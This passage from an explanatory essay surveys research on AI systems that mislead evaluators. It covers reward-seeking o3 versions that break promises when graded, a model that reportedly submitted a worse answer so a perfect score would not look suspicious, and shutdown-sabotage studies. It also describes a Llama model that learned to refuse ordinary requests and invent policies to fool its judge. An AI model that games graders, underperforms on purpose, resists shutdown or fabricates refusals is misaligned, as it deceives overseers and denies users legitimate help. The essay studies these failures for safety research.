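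This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. The evidence that training for approval caused this dependence is weaker, because the study followed a single training run and had no comparison run with different rewards. The trend might have appeared because later versions absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but the researchers examined these and other alternatives and found that none adequately explained it. The versions tested also had no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that customers used would have behaved.

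The experiment cannot show why the late version sought approval. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Both would break the promise when they expected a reward for it, but they might behave very differently once nobody was grading them.

### Stated reasoning and internal probes

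Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can look like confessions. In one transcript from the promise experiment, the late version's steps include a plan to make the promise and then break it, labeled "explicit deception". This is good evidence against a simple mistake in this case, because the conflict appears in the steps before the model acts. But the researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

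A model's stated reasoning is a poor measure of how often it acts to satisfy a grader. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy one in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, they acted to satisfy a grader without openly reasoning about one. Models also often reason about a grader without any clear effect on what they do.

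A model can make a reassuring choice for the same reason it would make a worrying one. Højmark and colleagues show a model that sided with users over the grader, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so. An investigator who recorded only the choice would have counted it as loyalty to users.

Stated reasoning is most convincing when it explains an action that would otherwise make little sense. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither confusion nor a simple habit of seeking high scores readily explains why a model would lower its own score.

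Probes can detect information that a model never writes down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know that an exam is being marked and still write what they believe. Højmark and colleagues make this distinction in their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

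Probes for deception often respond to something other than deception. Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes on text that contained no attempt to deceive, including sarcasm, games in which the user had asked for only wrong answers, and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive, so they were probably detecting falsehood or a suspicious-sounding topic.

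A probe's failure to detect deception doesn't prove that there was none. For example, Wen and colleagues' probe did barely better than chance on a model whose wrong programs had become harder to spot. The probe may have missed an intention to mislead, or there may have been none.

Changing a model's internal activity provides better evidence than only observing it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the model was using the representation. This doesn't show that the model meant to mislead anyone, because knowing how a task will be graded also helps a model do the task properly.

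### Reading intent into behaviour

Gupta and colleagues argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI claim more than their evidence supports. They say a model could produce the same deceptive-looking output by following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a learned rule such as "finish the task", or pursuing a goal of its own. An experiment that doesn't separate these explanations can show what the model did but not why.

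In one study, models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but other researchers later found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguity in the instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

They propose matching each claim to one of three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence would show how often the renters' chatbot gives a wrong deadline under stated conditions. Functional evidence would show that the answers have a harmful effect, such as renters believing the wrong deadline, and normally requires testing real people. Causal evidence would show what produces the answers, by changing the ratings, the instructions or something inside the model while ruling out other explanations. Højmark and colleagues' experiment provides causal evidence for the narrow claim that beliefs about the grader change behaviour,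 but it doesn't establish a general desire to deceive.

The criticism is weaker against claims of evaluator-driven deception, because these don't depend on the system's intentions. Gupta and colleagues themselves suggest that a study could define deception as systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. The approval-gap comparison measures something close to this, though it still needs the reliable labels, adequate samples and controls that Gupta and colleagues call for.

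The main argument against such strict standards is that waiting for proof can be dangerous. Governments delayed regulating tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent, partly because opponents kept asking for more evidence. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as proof of intent. This seems right for the renters' chatbot. The company should correct the deadline as soon as the lawyer finds the mistake, but claiming that the chatbot lied would require much more evidence.

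Human producers leave different evidence, such as messages, instructions and records of what they did after learning of a problem. Facebook's memos and the accounts of the GPT-4o launch are examples. If the renters' company's lawyer flagged the fourteen-day answer and the company kept it because it was popular, such records could show when a deception that began with renters' ratings became intentional.

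## Changing who judges, what they see and when

A renter may press thumbs-up when a chatbot says the landlord must return the deposit within fourteen days. On day fifteen, when the landlord correctly replies that the law allows thirty, the same renter would probably press thumbs-down. The chatbot's company could get this better-informed rating by asking later, showing the renter the law first, or asking a housing lawyer instead. Each change helps catch some errors, but selection then favours answers with errors the new evaluator still can't detect.

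### From clicks to viewing time

In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that it would stop choosing recommendations by counting clicks. It compared the old system to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, later gave an example on YouTube's blog. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer soon leaves, but the click still counts in the video's favour.

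*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the ranking system that YouTube later built. The system does not rank by clicks because this "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete" (quoted in The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, 2016). Its model predicts viewing time instead. In training, each display that led to a click counts in proportion to how long the user watched, and each display without a click counts once. Suppose 1,000 people see a video's thumbnail, 20 click, and each of those watches for five minutes. The model learns odds of 100 (minutes watched) to 980 (displays without a click), or 0.102, which is close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per display.

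With invented numbers, viewing time solves the Wimbledon problem:

| Video | Share who click | Average viewing time after a click | Viewing time per display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a bedroom, posing as match footage | 10% | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Real highlights | 4% | 5 minutes | 12 seconds |
| False claim that the match was fixed | 3% | 20 minutes | 36 seconds |

Switching the ranking from clicks to viewing time moves the bedroom video from first place to last. But it also moves the match-fixing video from last place to first, because viewers who believe the claim have no reason to stop watching. Ranking by viewing time penalizes only deception that viewers discover while watching.

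Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube made the change, according to Goodrow. In a post for creators, YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately. Neither result shows how many misleading videos were demoted. In response to the change, some creators shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others lengthened theirs to gain more viewing time. YouTube told both groups that this might not work, because the system measured how a video contributed to the whole viewing session.

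### Satisfaction surveys

People can also watch for a long time and regret it. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judges partly by surveys. Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube counts the time they spent on it as valued only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict how they would answer. It keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

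*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The company's app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. That yields at most one answer per 10,000 views, while every view produces behavioural data. To keep the behavioural data from outweighing the answers, the engineers gave the survey its own part of the model, then trained the main ranking to agree with that part.

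In a seven-day A/B test on two parts of the platform, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and the share of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Viewing time also rose by about 0.5%. The gains are small, but they suggest that a platform can use surveys without losing engagement.

Kuaishou's survey question can appear after only seven seconds of viewing, so it measures the immediate experience. Li and colleagues defend its validity by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the video. This suggests that viewers weren't answering carelessly, but it also means that the survey partly duplicates the behavioural data. Satisfied viewers can also be misinformed, and Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

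### Rating advice after the outcome

Viewers give most survey answers before they have acted on what they saw. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the rating of a chatbot's advice until the user knows how the decision turned out. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator has to predict whether the advice will work, and a chatbot can make that prediction more favorable by sounding optimistic. A rating given in hindsight depends on the actual result, which the chatbot can't improve by sounding optimistic.

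Real outcomes are slow, and collecting them would mean letting people make bad purchases, so the method simulates them. In the main version:

1. A simulated shopper needs a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and asks the chatbot about three products whose specifications only the chatbot can see.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A separate language model works out whether the purchase meets the shopper's need.
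4. The shopper learns this result and only then chooses the better of two such interactions.

Developers train the chatbot on these choices as usual. Mistakes in the simulated outcomes don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead, as long as the mistakes don't depend on what it told the shopper.

When the researchers trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true utility fell below zero. Utility is −1 if the shopper buys a product that lacks the required feature, 0 if they buy nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose.

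The researchers then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios, half with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
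| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they learned the outcome, so an A/B test of immediate satisfaction would not have shown that one was misleading its users. This is strong evidence for having people judge after they learn the outcome, when the outcome is clear and arrives soon.

However, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reflect whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product. Training on such ratings could favour chatbots that discourage users, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to do once a filter had stopped it from inventing confirmations. The method is also harder to apply to the man who fell out with his brother, because a simulation of what followed would mostly reflect the simulator's assumptions about families.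 Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need other forms of simulation.

Judging outputs by real outcomes avoids that problem when events settle the question. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model sees only the information available up to a certain date and predicts whether something will happen by a later one. Its reward depends on what happened, which nobody could have known when it made the prediction. This works for forecasts, but no later event will settle whether an answer described a court case fairly.

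### Showing raters the evidence

Where waiting isn't practical, a developer can give raters more information as they judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, that the type of information matters a lot. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, with gold labels from high-quality raters. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence.

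The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right more often than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using human votes for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As raters improved with practice, the quotations stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer made their judgments worse.

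Assistance can raise people's average accuracy while helping little in the cases that matter most here, those where the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested assistance on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. When people saw the AI's answers directly, they adopted wrong ones more often than not. Help that works mainly when the AI is right does little to reduce the false positive rate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise concludes that it is hard to help judges who know that an AI is usually, but not always, correct.

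For agents, better information means a record of what the agent did. A complete list of commands and error messages would remove the advantage of hiding a failed installation, as in Lang and colleagues' example. But the record has to be short enough for people to read, or they will look for shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers overseeing coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Training on such judgments would reward tidy plans and plentiful citations whether or not the work behind them was sound.

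Another option is to have an AI critique the work for the rater. CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, was an early example. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A critique also raises the same problem again, because the rater now has to judge whether the critic is right.

### Debate

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and can attack each other's arguments, and a less capable judge picks the winner. This is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an able opponent is looking for the flaw.

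Early results on debate were mixed. In 2022, short debates about long texts did not make judges more accurate. In later experiments, where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, debate worked better than hearing from a single adviser. Without that difference in information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people who were not experts in the subject, across five experiments. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose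 again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single adviser argued for one of the answers, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate group therefore finished about nine points higher than the single-adviser group. The difference between the two groups' changes was larger, about 19 points, but the debate group had started ten points lower and had more room to improve. After the debate, 42% of that group still chose the false statement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

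Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but by their own test the increase was not statistically significant. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels whose judges differed.

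The debaters in these experiments had not been trained on the judges' decisions. Training that rewards winning also selects among arguments, and it will favour misleading ones that judges can't refute. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that did involve training. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (high scores for work that misses the real goal) than standard training on an AI's feedback.

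### Experts and independent raters

YouTube dealt with videos that satisfied viewers but were false by adding evaluators whose judgments don't depend on enjoying them. As Goodrow describes it, trained evaluators follow public guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful, and experts such as doctors help with health topics. A model trained on their decisions then assesses every video on the site. The system promotes news videos that score as authoritative and demotes those it classifies as "borderline", whatever viewers think of them.

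After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended ones from channels they didn't subscribe to. An earlier limit on tabloid-style content raised total viewing time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Both figures come from YouTube. The first presumably counts only videos that YouTube's classifier recognises as borderline, so it would exclude any misleading videos the classifier misses. Expert judgment also has limits, because new rumours spread before experts have assessed them, and experts may disagree.

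A simpler change is to have someone other than the user rate the answer. This should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues are right in their conjecture about users who rate answers to their own questions. Suppose people who believe that muscle turns into fat pick the agreeing response 70% of the time, and everyone else picks it 40% of the time. If the believers rate their own conversations, the reward tilt is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points in favour of agreement. If independent raters judge those conversations instead, and 30% of them share the belief, the agreeing response wins 49% of comparisons and the tilt falls to −0.04, which is slightly against agreement.

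But if 80% of the independent raters share the misconception, the response that agrees with it wins 64% of comparisons, and the tilt rises back to 0.58. Independent raters therefore help most with unusual mistakes. They also know less about the user. Someone who asked how to fix a printer knows whether it now prints, while an independent rater can judge only whether the instructions sound right.

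### Agreement between opposed groups

On a divisive topic, independent raters bring loyalties of their own. Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to posts, tries to correct for this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes about a post, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. The software does not count these votes equally. In the basic version, which Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter described in *Birdwatch* (2022), it fits the formula

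predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

Here μ is the average rating, and i(rater) is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful. The two f terms represent viewpoint. The formula predicts a higher rating when the rater's and the note's f terms have the same sign, and a lower one when the signs are opposite. The software infers these viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. The remaining term, i(note), is the approval that shared viewpoints can't explain, and X displays a note only if this is high enough. The fitting procedure penalises large i terms more than large f terms, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where it can.

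Suppose a post says that a water company is poisoning a town, and 80 of the 100 raters distrust the company while 20 support it. One proposed note attacks the company's owners. It gets votes from 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, for a total of 74. Another note links to the test results and gets votes from 65% of each group, for a total of 65. The attack would win on total votes. A simplified version of the formula places the groups at viewpoints +1 and −1 and compares each note's support at the midpoint. The note with the test results wins there, with 65% to the attack's 50%.

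Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen this way were less likely to reshare the posts the notes were attached to. Allen and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) judged more than 97% of a sample of 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. The notes are weaker on speed than on accuracy. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after Twitter introduced the notes more widely, probably because the notes usually appeared after most of a post's spread had occurred.

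Requiring agreement also creates errors. An accurate note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it, so the most divisive falsehoods can be the hardest to correct. The formula removes the advantage a note gets from taking sides, but a false note can still succeed if both sides share the mistake. If 70% of each group thought that muscle turns into fat, a note saying so would get a high i(note), because viewpoint would explain none of its support.

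A platform could rank its whole feed in a similar way, by favouring posts that two opposed groups both approve of. This would probably reduce hostility, as Milli and colleagues' tie-breaking experiment suggests. Its effect on accuracy would depend on how often the groups were wrong about the same things.

### Automated judges

AI graders could avoid some human biases. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, because it need not inherit raters' preference for agreement. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges responses against a written set of principles, and developers train a reward model on those judgments. The grader did not ask the question, so it has no earlier opinion for a response to confirm and no feelings to spare. The principles still need to be written carefully. Bhattacharjee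 and colleagues showed that instructions emphasising empathy and social harmony made a grader favour inappropriate agreement.

Judges that reason step by step before giving a score agree more closely with stronger judges on standard tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such judges remain reliable when used to train another model. They had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, score responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score straight away, while others learned to copy the large model's reasoning before giving one. The researchers then used each judge to train chatbots, and had the large model score the chatbots' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

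With the judges that didn't reason, the chatbots followed the familiar pattern. Their scores from the small judge climbed almost to 9, while their scores from the large model eventually fell. Using a bigger judge only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, scores from the large model rose too, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, so the training looked successful judging by the scores alone.

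The researchers then read the responses and found that a Llama model trained with a reasoning judge had stopped answering requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing such text. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy banning what the user had requested. The Llama model used this strategy consistently across the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected. They rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn against the strategy, but that model still gave the responses high scores.

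The strategy also worked on a judge that played no part in the training. In Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama model's creative writing with a standard competitor's, and the Llama model won about 90% of the time, a better score than Gemini 2.5's. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, it scored only 39%. A version trained with a judge that compared two responses at a time scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts. Two other small models that the researchers trained did not reach the same level, so the outcome depends partly on the model.

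Liu and colleagues call the large model their "gold-standard" judge, but it saw the same text as the small judges and was fooled by the same trick, so its scores were not ground truth. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without copying the large model's reasoning, the chatbots fooled only the small judges, which suggests that the earlier judges had picked up the large model's weaknesses by copying its reasoning. Close agreement with the large model on a fixed test did not show that a judge was safe from exploitation. One judge that didn't reason but had a detailed marking guide agreed with the large model more closely than the smaller of the two main reasoning judges did, and chatbots trained on it still learned to exploit it.

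A person who had asked for the essay would have noticed at once that there wasn't one, so occasional human checks would have exposed this strategy. They would not expose a strategy that also fools people.

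## Limiting selection pressure and checking the winners independently

Even well-informed evaluators miss some misleading outputs. A company can limit the damage by selecting less strongly for approval, for example by testing two headlines instead of thirty or ending a chatbot's training sooner. It can also ask someone who played no part in choosing the winner to check it.

### How much selection is too much

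In the earlier best-of-N example, showing users the best of two responses instead of the best of ten cuts the misleading share from 65% to 19%. But weaker selection also gives up some of the qualities that the evaluator judges well. The best level of selection is the point beyond which more approval no longer brings more quality.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that point in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected responses with those, and then looked up the winners' gold scores. As selection grew stronger, gold scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept climbing. For best-of-N, the gain followed a simple curve:

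gold gain = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b depend on the reward model doing the selecting. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N. If the peak came at 19 draws, then, the whole gain would be gone by about 8,100. The researchers fitted the curve to data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

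In these experiments, RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. Training settled sooner, but the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A developer can't find the stopping point by watching the reward model's score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-N selection with up to 405 draws. The standard model gave the highest scores, but the outputs it selected received the lowest gold scores.

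Developers can safely apply stronger selection as they collect more preference data, but the safe limit rises slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. This is because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Permitting a KL divergence much larger than ln M therefore lets the policy change further without any information about which changes are good.

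In their experiments, gold gains followed this pattern closely as the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000. Under the simplest version of the theory, this 500-fold increase raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%. The theory also assumes that raters' choices follow the gold score apart from random noise. If raters consistently favour agreement, more comparisons will only train the reward model to reproduce that bias more precisely.

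Penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point limits how much it changes, but not what it learns. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with such a penalty. Gold scores levelled off instead of collapsing, so the penalty seemed to be working. They then asked the models about some 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Models trained against one reward model invented details in 97–100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained against a different reward model invented details much less often, but they left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Neither reward model could check facts. The first gave higher scores to confident specifics and the second to appearing diligent, and the models learned to produce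 whichever scored well.

### A penalty for agreeing with mistaken users

A developer who knows which kind of misleading response the reward model favours can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic.

Take a prompt in which the user is wrong. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over the rest. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), so the odds stay where they started if m₁e^(−βλ) = m₀, or

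λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training won't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. This is the formula in Theorem 6.

In the running example, misleading responses start at 10% and get double weight. The penalty at β = 1 is ln 2, or about 0.69, which halves their weight and returns their share to 10%.

The theorem also shows that this policy is the closest to the ordinary trained policy among all those that agree no more often than the base policy. The KL divergence between two policies has one part for how often each agrees and another for how each spreads probability within the agreeing responses and within the rest. The penalty is the same for every agreeing response, so it leaves the second part at zero. The first part is smallest when agreement falls only to the permitted level. The model therefore keeps what it learned in training about, say, clear writing.

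The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't reduce the original 10%. Doubling the penalty to ln 4 would cut the share to 5.3%, but that would no longer be the smallest correction. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical. A single penalty for all prompts keeps average agreement at its old level, though agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The method also needs a detector that identifies when the user is wrong and when a response agrees. If the detector misses 30% of agreeing responses because they endorse the mistake only by implication, the agreeing share rises to 12.6% with the same penalty at β = 1. At β = 5 it reaches 53%, and the detector misses over nine-tenths of those responses. If the detector classified correct users as wrong, the model would be penalised for agreeing with them.

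Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That result is encouraging, but best-of-N doesn't update the model, so the model could not learn forms of agreement that the signal misses.

### Random audits during training

Gold labels are usually too expensive to collect for every response, but a developer can afford them for a sample. Wang and colleagues tested this approach by auditing some responses during training. Each response received the ordinary reward model's score unless it was audited. Audited responses received their gold score, minus a penalty if the ordinary score was higher by more than a set tolerance.

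The researchers varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine, keeping their product constant. They also tried a targeted audit, which checked a response whenever two reward models' scores for it differed by more than a threshold. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which AI judges preferred the trained model's response to one from before training.

| Audit | Share of responses audited | Size of fine | Win rate |
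|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% (5% planned) | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because a rare, very large penalty lets a few responses dominate a training update. Two common alternatives did worse than no audit, with win rates of 60.4% for a penalty on length and 61.4% for taking the lower score from two reward models.

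The targeted audit had the highest win rate, but it raised the win rate by about as much per audit as random checks did. Its weakness is that a model can learn what triggers an audit. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more responses than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, which have no such threshold. They call this a first sign of avoidance, but the difference could be due to chance. The total number of audits rose during training, so the model wasn't avoiding them on a large scale.

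These results come from one small model and one reward model, and the gold scores also come from AI models. The win rate measures general quality, so it doesn't show whether audits would have stopped the invented details about nonexistent towns.

### Keeping a test out of selection

Once audits affect the reward, the model is trained partly to satisfy the gold score. Wang and colleagues therefore didn't rely on that score to judge the audited models and used separate judges for the win rates. The same precaution applies to any check on a finished model, because a test used to help choose a model is no longer an independent check on it.

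The winner's curse applies to audits too. Suppose a company builds twenty versions of the renters' chatbot, each of which misleads users in 10% of its answers, and a housing lawyer audits 200 answers from each. The version with the fewest misleading answers in the audit will show a rate of about 6% by luck alone.

Auditing new answers from that version would correct for luck but not for the lawyer's blind spots. If the lawyer doesn't notice when a chatbot leaves out a tenant's obligations, versions that leave them out will do well in every audit. Each time the company uses the lawyer's verdict to choose among versions, it selects for that omission, just as it would by selecting on renters' ratings. The company could keep a second expert's judgment out of development and ask for it only before launch.

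A pass-or-fail check also becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. If a test wrongly passes a bad version one time in twenty, and a company submits twenty equally bad versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

### Private and changing tests

A company can also prepare its model for a test whose contents it knows. It might train a chatbot to correct the 200 misconceptions on a public list, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat, but the chatbot might still give renters the wrong deadline.

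Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between a developer who wants a high score and an evaluator who wants models that do well on everything people need. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private set, the developer's best strategy is to do well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up. The loss to society is then at most

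4B × (distance between what the developer expects and what people need),

where B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task. The distance runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap.

Under this scheme, a developer doesn't know what the evaluator knows, so it may work on problems the evaluator has never thought of. But every round of testing reveals some of the tasks. In the paper's simplest repeated game, where the developer starts with accurate expectations, the loss after m revealed tasks is at most 4B × m/(m + F), where F is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and ten revealed each week, this limit reaches 20% of its maximum after ten weeks and 50% after forty. The actual loss could be much smaller.

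Evaluators can slow this down by revealing fewer tasks at a time, but this makes the scores noisier. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind isn't enough, because the developer still learns which kinds to expect. Truong and colleagues argue that evaluators have to keep finding and filling gaps, for instance by adding questions about rental deposits after tenants complain. In their simulations, which used exam results from 48 AI models, the loss kept growing without such corrections, but rose and then fell with them. The researchers did not study how real developers behave, and they acknowledge that private tests can make evaluators less accountable to the public.

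A private test helps only if its graders can recognise a misleading answer, and keeping the test private does not make them better at this. In Eicher's simulation, changing the tests did not help when the evaluator's judgment stayed the same.

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures from automated audits. In 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5 transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell how much worse, if at all, the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Testing on samples of ordinary conversations would reduce the problem.

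### Who can stop a release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch, even if users liked the model. A reviewer who can block a launch needs evidence that doesn't come from users' approval, and a pass mark set before the results come in. Otherwise managers can always decide that a popular version is good enough.

Developers now publish many more results, mostly in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which discourage or dismiss the user or moralise, became slightly more common. Reporting both is useful because a developer could otherwise lower a model's sycophancy score by making it disagree with everyone.

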